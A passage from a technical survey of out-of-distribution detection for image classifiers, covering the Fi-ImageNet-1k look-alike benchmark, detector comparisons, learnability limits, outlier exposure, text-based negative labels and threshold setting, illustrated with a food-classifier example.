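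An earlier project, ReImageNet, had checked the labels of all 50,000 validation images. Its annotators could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. They marked 474 as outside the classes and 2,123 as uncertain. For Fi-ImageNet-1k, two new annotators examined each of the 2,597 images independently, using five kinds of evidence:

- a description of the image by the AI model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
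- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label

If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and they accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. They confirmed 655 images as OOD, found a known class in 962 and left 980 undecided. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as outside the classes, 197 showed a known class, so the judgement is hard even for trained people.

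The 655 images cover 522 different things, including a Denison barb (a fish) under the label "electric ray", a black-footed cat under "lynx" and a diesel locomotive under "electric locomotive". About 55% of the images show something closely related to their original class. The rest include looser matches, such as a cloudy sky under "wool".

The next table gives the lowest FPR95 that any of the 21 detectors reached. DINOv2 and DINOv3-7B learned their features from unlabelled images. Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a last layer for each on ImageNet.

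| Classifier | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 59.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 73.3% | 32.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 69.2% | 26.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.0% | 24.2% |
| DINOv2 | 68.7% | 29.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 67.8% | 17.0% |
| EVA02-L | 65.0% | 16.9% |
| DINOv3-7B | 64.4% | 18.1% |

A stronger classifier helps much more on NINCO than on these look-alikes. Replacing the ResNet-50 with EVA02-L removes 72% of the errors on NINCO but only 19% of those on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Even with DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, about 260 times as many as the ResNet-50, the best detector accepts almost two thirds of the look-alikes. None of the 22 other classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested did better.

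These rates apply to an unusually difficult kind of image. The people who built ImageNet accepted each of the 655 images as an example of a known class. For the food classifier, the closest equivalent would be an onion tart that looks like a pizza. The rates are a poor estimate of how often a detector would miss a selfie. NINCO or the far-OOD sets are more relevant for that.

### How precise are results from 655 images?

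If a detector accepts a share p of n independently chosen images, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.65 and n = 655, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61.3% to 68.7%. The 0.6-point difference between EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B is therefore too small to show which is better. EVA02-L's results on Fi-ImageNet-1k and NINCO differ by 48 points, far more than sampling error could produce.

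Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the effect of using so few images by drawing 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the other OOD sets. The average FPR95 over the samples was always within 0.13 points of the result for the full set, so a small set makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The order of the best detectors is less certain, because the top two were less than three points apart on each classifier.

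Among the 30 classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to have a lower FPR95. The rank correlation was −0.61, a clearer link than Krumpl and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Krumpl and colleagues held design, size and training images fixed, while these classifiers differ in all three. Larger training collections appear to be one cause of the clearer link. In seven pairs of otherwise matching classifiers, first training on ImageNet-21K lowered FPR95 by an average of 4.7 points.

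Part of that gain may arise because a classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already learned to recognise some of the supposedly unknown classes in an OOD set. The most obvious case is SSB-hard, whose classes all come from ImageNet-21K.

### Why activation-shaping detectors rank high in one study and low in the other

SCALE and ASH were among the best detectors in the comparison of 56 ResNet-50s, but Rozumnyi and colleagues describe the activation- and weight-shaping detectors as the weakest group on Fi-ImageNet-1k. These detectors' individual FPR95 results are more mixed than that.

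| Detector | ResNet-50 | SwinV2-B | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 85.8% | 78.0% | 78.3% | 70.5% | 78.4% |
| Energy score | 88.9% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 67.2% | 73.3% |
| ReAct | 96.9% | 75.7% | 78.5% | 66.7% | 75.2% |
| SCALE | 86.3% | 93.7% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| DICE | 88.4% | 88.4% | 97.3% | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| ASH-S | 86.4% | 95.1% | 95.7% | 87.2% | 92.2% |
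| Nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 75.3% | 82.0% |
| fDBD | 89.3% | 82.6% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 75.6% | 70.5% | 65.0% | 70.3% |

The group ranks poorly mainly because of ASH-S and DICE. On average, ReAct and SCALE did better than confidence, nearest neighbours and fDBD, but both did worse than the plain energy score they are meant to improve.

The choice of networks explains much of the conflict. Only one of the eight classifiers is a ResNet-50, and it was trained with an improved recipe. Its FPR95 was 88.9% with the energy score and rose to 96.9% with ReAct, which is consistent with Krumpl's finding that clipping suits networks with plain training.

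ASH also assumes that a network's features are never negative, which is true of a ResNet-50, but a vision transformer's features can be. For example, the activations (3, 1, −0.5, −1, −2) sum to 0.5. ASH-S keeps the top two, which sum to 4, and divides the original sum by the new one. The resulting ratio, 0.125, no longer measures how evenly the activity is spread. Pruning also removes the −2, which may be important evidence for or against a class.

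Gursoy and Mansard provide a better test of the network's role, because they used the same five OpenOOD sets for every classifier. Changing the network from a ResNet-50 to a ViT-B/16 reversed the order of SCALE and confidence. On the ResNet-50, SCALE had an AUROC of 88.9% and confidence had 80.6%. On the ViT-B/16, SCALE had 67.0% and confidence had 79.8%. GEN's AUROC varied much less, from 83.3% to 92.8% across their four classifiers.

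The name of the network is still not enough to predict which detector will do better. On the ViT-B/16 tested with Fi-ImageNet-1k, SCALE did better than confidence, with an FPR95 of 70.8% compared with 78.3%. The two studies used different images, and their transformers were probably trained differently.

Krumpl and colleagues ranked detectors by their average AUROC over all eight OOD sets, including digits and synthetic pictures, on which detectors differ widely. On the look-alikes, detectors can score almost the same. For the ResNet-50 in the table, confidence, SCALE and ASH-S score within 0.6 points of one another, so their ranking on these images means little. A developer choosing a detector would learn more from a small test with the actual classifier and unsuitable images it could plausibly receive than from either ranking.

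Detectors based on a single signal can also perform poorly on images with small changes designed to mislead a classifier. Gursoy and Mansard tested 15 existing detectors on four classifiers and averaged the AUROC over ten kinds of attack. Each detector averaged below 60% on at least one classifier.

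## What known classes alone cannot teach, and what outside images and text labels add

Nearly all the detectors described so far use a classifier trained only on images of its known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no formula can make such a classifier reliably detect unknown classes.

Training a classifier to tell cats from dogs strengthens features that separate the two animals, such as the shape of the ears. It doesn't push the classifier to learn features for wings or engines, because those don't help to distinguish the two. If the outline of an airplane triggers the feature for pointed ears, the classifier may label it "cat" with high confidence.

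According to Li and colleagues, existing detectors measure the wrong quantity. A developer wants to know whether an image comes from outside the training distribution, but output-based detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign, and distance-based detectors measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images.

### Unknown classes with familiar features

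Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it dogs as OOD images, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Any sign of a furry animal is enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks, so the network did not learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

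A classifier with 1,000 classes has to learn many more distinctions. To estimate how much is still missing from the features, Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers and trained an "oracle" for each, a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features using examples of both. A developer without the OOD images could not build one, but its AUROC on new images suggests how well any detector could do with those features. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of unknown classes taken from ImageNet-21K, even the oracles could not separate ID from OOD images cleanly. Li and colleagues call the gap between an oracle's AUROC and 100% the "irreducible error".

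"Irreducible" is a little too strong. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary through feature space, so a detector with a curved boundary could in principle do better. Earlier layers, which GRAM uses, may also contain details that the last features lack.

Even when the features contain the difference, a detector has to find it among many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most, on the ID and OOD images together. They tried keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions and chose the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the choice depended on the OOD images, so a developer who doesn't know what users will upload can't know which directions to keep. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made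 detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

### Uncertainty about the label

Output-based detectors cannot recover a difference that is missing from the features, because the logits are computed from the features. They also rely on uncertainty about the label, which often doesn't match how unfamiliar an image is. Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate cars from trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs "truck", with almost the same confidence as for real trucks.

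A detector can also make the opposite error and reject a familiar image because several labels are correct. Given a photograph of a laptop on a desk, a classifier may split its probability between "laptop" and "desk", so its confidence is low even though both are known classes. When Li and colleagues tested how well output-based scores separate such ImageNet images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%.

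They also report that these scores do no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the category includes known classes such as zebras, which a detector should accept. But the scores still did poorly in broader tests over 14 models and three OOD collections, where plain confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and maximum logit, entropy and the energy score each averaged over 60%.

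A detector can be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity, as long as what it measures usually differs between familiar and unfamiliar images. The best detector for EVA02-L, for example, accepts only 1.2% of the plant images in iNaturalist. Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is fundamentally flawed, but their objection is much stronger for an onion tart, which shares most of its visible features with a pizza, than for a car park.

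### Larger models and more data

Larger models trained on more varied images learn more features, so they should lose less of the information a detector needs. Li and colleagues tested twelve models and found that this loss of information shrinks slowly. The oracle for the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained on a huge collection of internet images, still fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. On every model, the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle.

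In a separate comparison of 54 models, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for some of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of the test's supposedly unknown classes. This overlap makes the test too easy, but the same pretraining could help in deployment. If a food classifier's backbone has already learned to recognise noodles, its features are more likely to separate noodles from the three known dishes.

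More images of the known classes do not necessarily improve detection. Some detectors train several networks, or estimate a range of plausible weights for one network, and treat disagreement among the predictions as a warning. The disagreement shrinks as training data accumulate, because fewer sets of weights remain plausible. More truck images make the boundary between trucks and dogs more certain, but the classifier is just as likely to receive a photograph of something else. When Li and colleagues added training images for a last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

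### Why density models can fail too

Density-based detectors reject an image x if its estimated density under the training data, p(x), is low, without using the classifier. This seems closer to what the developer wants to know, but Nalisnick and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues cite, found that these models can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

One cause is that normalizing flows, which turn images into simple random numbers through reversible steps, tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the picture shows. Another is that the point of highest density need not be typical. Mahalanobis++ gives the example of a Gaussian in which nearly every vector has a length of about 32, yet the density is highest at the zero vector.

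Li and colleagues also make a more general argument from Bayes' rule. Let q(x) be the density of outside images, and π their share of the images the system receives. The probability that x comes from outside is

πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)).

The probability that an image comes from outside the known classes depends on the ratio of q, its density among outside images, to p, its density among known-class images, so p alone can't determine it. Suppose π, the share of images that come from outside, is 20%, and two images both have p = 2. If q is 8 for one and 0.5 for the other, their probabilities of coming from outside are 50% and about 6%.

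A better model of the familiar data can therefore be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The correct density model, centred on 0, gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while a badly wrong one, centred far to the left, gives 92.1% because it scores lower values as more familiar.

The wrong model does better here only because all the OOD values lie on one side. If half of them came from a curve centred on −2, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 50%, while the correct model's would still reach 85.5%. The example shows that the best detector depends on the OOD data, but it gives a developer who knows nothing about those data no reason to prefer a wrong density model.

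The same conflict appeared in experiments with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian for each class to the features of a ResNet-50, as Mahalanobis distance does, and then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The fit to the ID images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. They also tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and used its error as the score. This score did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, because the model often restored noisy textures accurately even though it had trained only on ImageNet.

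### When detection is learnable

Experiments can't rule out the possibility of a better detector. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what any algorithm could achieve if it sees only labelled ID images. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible for its type of model as the number of training images grows. The algorithm must do this at a guaranteed rate for every combination of ID and OOD data under consideration.

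If every combination is allowed, detection is not learnable for any type of model that can divide images into accepted and rejected in more than one way. The reason is that the two sources can overlap, so some images could come from either. Suppose a fifth of the food classifier's dish photographs and a fifth of the other uploads show something round and baked, photographed from so far away that it could be a pizza or an onion tart, and the detector handles everything else perfectly.

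If 10% of uploads come from outside, the detector should accept the ambiguous pictures, which gives an error rate of 0.2 × 10% = 2%. If 90% come from outside, it should reject them, which also gives 2%. But the training images contain no information about that share, and adding more photographs of pizza doesn't change this. An algorithm that always accepts the ambiguous pictures has an error rate of 18% when 90% of uploads come from outside, and one that always rejects them has the same error rate when 10% do.

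Fang and colleagues state that detection is learnable only if the lowest possible error changes linearly as the share of outside images rises. In the example, that error rises to 10% when the share is one half and then falls, so the condition fails.

Removing the overlap isn't always enough. Detection remains unlearnable if three things hold:

- The type of model has limited flexibility, which Fang and colleagues measure by the largest number of points it can divide into two groups in every possible way.
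- For every possible image, at least one model of this type would reject it.
- At least one model of this type accepts infinitely many different images.

Neural networks commonly have limited flexibility in this sense. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per colour channel can take 256 to the power of 150,528 forms, so a guarantee that depends on the set being finite has little practical value.

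The paper also proves that if only a finite number of ID distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single model can be nearly optimal on both the known classes and all the outside data under consideration. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can be learnable for far-OOD images, which differ clearly in content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, proves similar limits for AUROC, which does not depend on the share of outside data.

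These limits partly reflect a strict definition of learnability. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one number of training examples that is enough in every case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the number vary. They show that several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. However, developers may then find it hard to know whether a given collection is large enough.

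### Training on outside images

Outlier exposure gives the classifier some information about what lies outside its classes, by training it to answer a collection of outside images with an even spread of probability. For K classes, the quantity to minimise is

L = −log p_y(x) + α · [−(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′)],

averaged over the training images. Here x is a familiar image with the correct label y, x′ is an outside image, and α sets the weight of the second term.

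If the food classifier gives a selfie the probabilities 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, the term in square brackets is 1.84. If it gives each dish a probability of one third, the term is 1.10, its lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the confidence on selfies towards 33%. Whether it also lowers the confidence on car parks depends on what the network has learned from the selfies.

In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual target, an even spread, discards useful information. A school bus is more like a truck than a cat, but an even spread gives both classes the same probability. Their method, AOE, divides the network's logits for the outside image by a temperature T between 1 and 10 and uses the softmax of the result as the target. For the logits 4, 2 and 1 and T = 4, the target is 48%, 29% and 23%. Training on this target makes the network less confident but keeps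 the classes in the same order.

The temperature T is learned during training. One loss term pulls the softened target towards a uniform distribution, and another pulls the network's output towards the softened target. The version with the best overall results trains the network's weights and T together.

The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-18. ImageNet-200 is a selection of 200 ImageNet-1k classes. (As with other OpenOOD results, these figures are best compared only with one another.)

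| Known classes | OOD group | Confidence, ordinary training | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

Outlier exposure more than halves FPR95 on CIFAR-10, but the choice of outside images may explain much of this. For both CIFAR classifiers, the outside images came from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplied one of the near-OOD test sets. The outside images and that test set shared no classes, but they probably looked similar. With CIFAR-100, the gain was large on near-OOD images and small on far-OOD images, which include handwritten digits and house numbers.

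On ImageNet-200, the outside images came from the other 800 ImageNet-1k classes. Despite this variety, outlier exposure lowered FPR95 by only about two percentage points on near-OOD images and hardly at all on far-OOD images. AUROC on far-OOD images fell from 90.1% with ordinary training to 88.2% with outlier exposure, and AOE raised it only to 89.2%. LogitNorm, which changes the training loss but uses no outside images, did much better on far-OOD images, with an FPR95 of 25.3%.

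AOE's own contribution is therefore modest except on CIFAR-100's far-OOD images. The gains in its abstract are slightly larger than those in the table because they come from the better of two versions on each test. Learning the temperature also matters less than softening the target. On CIFAR-10, a fixed temperature of 4.5 gave 18.7% on near-OOD and 11.4% on far-OOD images, close to AOE's results.

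Li and colleagues tested the dependence on outside images more directly by giving a classifier an extra class for everything unknown. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples for the extra class were cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. An "other" class made up of selfies would probably have the same weakness with photos of noodles.

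Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at its main task. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, it reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than ten percent on images of known classes whose appearance had changed, for example through blur or a different image source. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, Wan's group found that accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%. A developer who checks only ordinary test accuracy could therefore miss the damage.

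### Comparing images with text

A vision-language model can bring in outside classes without any pictures of them. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which learn from a very large number of pictures with captions. Each turns its input into a vector of length 1, and training moves a picture and its caption close together. To classify a photograph, the model compares its vector h with the vector t of each class name. Rozumnyi and colleagues write the strength of a match as

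a(x, t) = exp(h · t / τ),

where h · t is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and the temperature τ is 0.01. The vector for each name is an average over eight short phrases that contain it.

MCM, a detector for these models, applies softmax to the matches with the known class names and takes the largest value:

S(x) = max_c a(x, t_c) / Σⱼ a(x, tⱼ)

MCM has the same weakness as softmax confidence in an ordinary classifier. Suppose a selfie has cosines of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 with "pizza", "sushi" and "salad". Dividing by 0.01 gives 20, 19 and 18, and the largest softmax value, which is the MCM score, is 67%. If all three cosines were 0.10 higher, the matches would be much stronger, but the score would still be 67%.

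NegLabel adds names that are not known classes, called negative labels. Its score is the share of the total match that belongs to the known names:

S(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / (Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σₘ a(x, t̂ₘ)),

where the t̂ₘ are the vectors of the negative labels. If the list contains "face" and its cosine with the selfie is 0.25, the score falls to 1%. If the list contains only "car park", with a cosine of 0.15, the score is 99.6%. The detector works for the selfie only if the list includes something that describes it.

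This score is closer than the others to the quantity in Bayes' rule because it compares evidence for the known classes with evidence for something else. The negative labels stand in for q, the density of outside images, which a model of the familiar data lacks. They are a rough substitute, since a list of names doesn't show how often users upload each thing.

The original NegLabel takes its words from WordNet and keeps those least similar to the known class names. This suits far-OOD images, but "onion tart" would be unlikely to make the list because it is too similar to "pizza".

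### How much the right words help

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several lists on the 655 look-alikes in Fi-ImageNet-1k, using eight vision-language models without further training on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 for three of the models and the average for all eight.

| Text labels | CLIP-B/16 | OpenCLIP-H/14 | SigLIP2-g | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class names only | 87.0% | 72.5% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
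| With 5,000 WordNet labels | 80.2% | 71.1% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| With machine-written labels | 73.4% | 53.6% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| With both lists | 71.7% | 54.4% | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| With the true outside labels | 33.6% | 8.7% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

The first row gives the best of seven scores for each model. For SigLIP2-g that was an entropy score, not MCM.

To produce the machine-written labels, Rozumnyi and colleagues prompted a GPT language model for 20 classes closely related to each ImageNet class and removed any that were already known classes, which left about 19,600 names. These labels helped much more than the WordNet labels, and combining the two lists changed the average by only 0.2 percentage points, so closeness to the known classes mattered most on these images.

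With known class names only, SigLIP2-g did worse than the best ordinary ImageNet classifier, which had an FPR95 of 64.4%. It did considerably better with the machine-written names. The comparison may favour these names somewhat, since more than half of the look-alikes are close relatives of a known class, which is what the language model had to list. On NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, the combined list did better than either list alone, so the distant WordNet labels are useful when the outside images are more varied.

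The last row uses the 522 correct names for the test images. No developer could have this list, because it would require knowing in advance what every unsuitable picture shows. The 6.0% is therefore an estimate of how far better labels could lower the error, not the performance of a usable detector. This bound is measured rather than proven, and different wording might lower the error slightly further.

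The figure may be optimistic for two other reasons. A list of 522 names contains few irrelevant ones that could match a familiar photograph by accident, but a practical list needs thousands of names. The annotators also kept only images they could name with confidence, and a text-based detector would probably do worse on images that are hard to name.

Even so, the drop from 71.8% to 6.0% shows that missing features are not the main obstacle for SigLIP2-g. Both figures come from the same image vectors, with only the text and the score formula changed, so the vectors must already contain most of the information needed to distinguish, say, a Denison barb from an electric ray.

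This supports the central part of the objection by Li and colleagues, because the model needed information from outside the known classes twice, as captions during training and as negative labels during detection. But it also gives less reason for broader pessimism about unknown classes. An ordinary classifier may never learn the difference between an onion tart and a pizza, but a model trained on captions may already have learned it, in which case it needs only text labels to use it.

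A developer could use such a model as a separate detector and keep the existing classifier for the labels. Adding "noodles", "onion tart" and "selfie" to a list is much easier than collecting photographs and retraining. But each new name can also match photographs of the known dishes. If a photograph of a pizza has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "pizza" and 0.29 with a newly added "flatbread", its NegLabel score drops from nearly 100% to 73%, so the developer has to check the list against those photographs too.

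## Setting the threshold and handling flagged images

A detector gives every image a score, and the developer has to choose the score below which the system withholds its label. Published comparisons mostly don't require this choice, because AUROC covers all thresholds and FPR95 fixes the threshold by convention. In a deployed system, the threshold determines how many images someone has to handle each day.

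### Choosing the number

The developer needs only familiar images to set the threshold. For the food classifier, they could take 10,000 photographs of pizza, sushi and salad that the network did not train on, sort them by score and place the threshold at the 500th lowest score. About 5% of new photographs of the same kind will then fall below it. Using training photographs would make the threshold too strict because they usually get higher scores than new ones.

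The 5% figure is also less precise with fewer photographs. Its standard error is about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 photographs and 1.5 points with 200, so with 200 the true share of rejected dishes could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

Accepting 95% of familiar images is only a convention. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) mentions two other targets: rejecting a fixed share of images, such as 20%, or capping the error rate among accepted images at a level such as 5%. The error-rate target requires labelled images to show which answers were wrong. Neither target requires calibrated scores, since only the order of the scores matters.

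### A day with 100,000 images

If the food app receives 100,000 images a day, 1% of them OOD, and the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, the system flags 4,950 of the 99,000 ID images. With an FPR95 of 22.8%, which ASH-S reached on the older ImageNet tests, it also flags 772 of the 1,000 OOD images and lets 228 pass, so 13.5% of the 5,722 flags are correct. With an FPR95 of 65%, about the best result of any ordinary classifier on the look-alikes from ImageNet's own validation set, 650 OOD images pass and 6.6% of the flags are correct.

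If π is the share of OOD images and F is the FPR95, the share of correct flags is

π(1 − F) / (π(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − π)).

| OOD share | FPR95 | Dishes flagged | OOD images flagged | OOD images accepted | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.8% | 4,500 | 7,720 | 2,280 | 63.2% |
| 10% | 65% | 4,500 | 3,500 | 6,500 | 43.8% |
| 1% | 22.8% | 4,950 | 772 | 228 | 13.5% |
| 1% | 65% | 4,950 | 350 | 650 | 6.6% |
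| 0.1% | 22.8% | 4,995 | 77 | 23 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 65% | 4,995 | 35 | 65 | 0.7% |

The same detector can therefore be right about most of the images it flags or almost none of them, depending on what users upload. Neither FPR95 nor AUROC reflects this, because neither depends on the relative numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. A developer can estimate π, the share of uploads that are unfamiliar, by checking a random sample, although a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten unfamiliar images if π is 1%.

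A detector can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. When π is 1%, only about 1% of randomly flagged images would be unfamiliar, compared with 13.5% of the images the stronger detector flags. The stronger detector also reduces the share of unfamiliar images among those accepted from 1% to 0.24%, while the weaker one reduces it to 0.69%.

### When the ordinary images change

The threshold is fixed, but the scores of ordinary images can change. If many users start photographing their food in dim restaurants, the dishes will probably get lower scores. Suppose the scores of dishes follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 5% of dishes then lies 1.64 standard deviations below the average. If the average drops by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 12.6% of dishes, and the number of flagged dishes rises from 4,950 to about 12,500 a day.

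Predictions on accepted images can also become less reliable. Jaeger and colleagues tested this with ConfidNet, a small extra network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. On CIFAR-100, they chose the threshold that accepted the most images while keeping the chance that the error rate would exceed 15% under a set limit. The guarantee held on new images of the same kind, but the error rate began to exceed 15% as corruptions such as blur became more severe. A stricter limit gave some extra margin, but nobody can calculate in advance how much margin a future change will require.

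One warning sign is a rise in the total share of flagged images. In the food app it would rise from 5.7% to about 13%, but the same rise could come from more users uploading things other than food. The developer would have to look at some of the flagged images to find out the cause.

### One threshold for every kind of unfamiliar image

Researchers usually test a detector on one OOD collection at a time, and some choose a new threshold for each collection. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that a deployed system has one threshold for everything it receives. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network trained to preserve distances between images, as detectors for CIFAR-10. For each detector, they fixed one threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the share of OOD images that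 each detector accepted.

| Detector | TinyImageNet | LSUN scenes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| SNGP | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

ODIN accepted about one in 23 images from one collection but about half of the house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also set the threshold using CIFAR-100 images, at the point where the detector wrongly accepted those images at the same rate as it wrongly rejected CIFAR-10 images. With that threshold, ODIN accepted only 17.0% of the house numbers, but it rejected 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 images.

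AUROC doesn't capture this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is 100% whenever some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, even if a slightly different threshold would fail badly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose another measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), on which detectors do better when they keep the two groups' scores far apart.

AUTC assumes scores between 0 and 1 that are higher for unfamiliar images, the reverse of the usual convention. At each threshold, one curve gives the share of ID images wrongly flagged and another the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so lower is better, and 50% means no separation. The area under the first curve equals the average score of the ID images, and the area under the second equals 1 minus the average score of the OOD images. The measure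 therefore simplifies to

AUTC = (1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)) / 2.

In one of their simulated examples, two detectors both have an AUROC of 100% but AUTC values of 5.2% and 42.7%. The average scores are about 0.01 and 0.91 for the first detector, and 0.27 and 0.42 for the second. A small error in the threshold would matter much more for the second.

However, stretching the scores can improve AUTC without improving the detector. Suppose every ID image scores 0.4 and every OOD image scores 0.6, so AUTC is 40%. Rescaling 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.9 would lower AUTC to 10%, but it would also enlarge any drift in the scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that such transformations affect AUTC.

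Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' own results also show that a method with a better AUTC can be worse at detecting unfamiliar images. On TinyImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4% compared with 33.6%) but accepts more than three times as many unfamiliar images at the fixed threshold. Results at one fixed threshold on several collections are more useful to a developer, and the researchers recommend reporting these as well.

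### Which images should the system reject?

The person running the app wants to prevent wrong answers, so it is useful to flag a salad that the classifier would label "sushi", even though the arithmetic above counts every flagged dish as a false alarm. If the food classifier labels 95% of dishes correctly, it mislabels 4,950 of the 99,000 dishes, which happens to be the number that the detector flags. If these were the same dishes, all 5,722 flags would prevent a wrong answer. If the detector flagged dishes regardless of whether their labels were right, only about 248 of the flagged dishes would have wrong labels, and 17.8% of all flags would prevent a wrong answer.

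Xia and Bouganis, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore judge a detector by the answers that remain. In selective classification, a system may decline to answer, and its risk is the average cost of the answers it does give. Let C be the number of accepted images with correct labels, W the number of accepted ID images with wrong labels, and U the number of accepted OOD images. The risk is then

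R = (βW + (1 − β)U) / (C + W + U).

The developer chooses β, a number between 0 and 1, to express how serious it is to mislabel an image from a known class compared with giving any label to an image from an unknown class. At β = 0.5, the two errors are equally serious.

Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them with nine OOD collections. The threshold accepted 95% of the correctly labelled images, and the table gives the share of other images it also accepted. The near-OOD images show ImageNet classes related to the 200 used in training.

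| Score | Mislabelled ID images | OOD images, average | Near-OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Energy score | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 80.3% |
| SIRC | 54.0% | 30.1% | 58.9% |

On average, the energy score and ViM accept fewer OOD images than confidence does, but more familiar images that the classifier has mislabelled. Suppose the same rates applied to the food app, with 94,050 correctly labelled dishes, 4,950 mislabelled ones and 1,000 unfamiliar images. Confidence would accept 2,580 mislabelled dishes and 433 unfamiliar images, for a risk of 1.63% at β = 0.5. The energy score would accept fewer unfamiliar images (353) but more mislabelled dishes (3,455), for a higher risk of 2.04%.

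The energy score would be better here if labelling an unfamiliar image were more than about ten times as bad as mislabelling a dish. It would also be better if the two errors were equally bad but 20% of the uploads were unfamiliar, with a risk of 6.0% compared with 6.5%.

Xia and Bouganis attribute the difference to how classifiers learn. Training fits the softmax values to the probability of each label, so these values are a good guide to whether a label is right. Scores that use other information may be better for detecting unfamiliar images but less useful for judging whether a label is right.

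SIRC, their own detector, keeps a softmax score and adds a second one taken from the features:

S(x) = −(S₁max − S₁)(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

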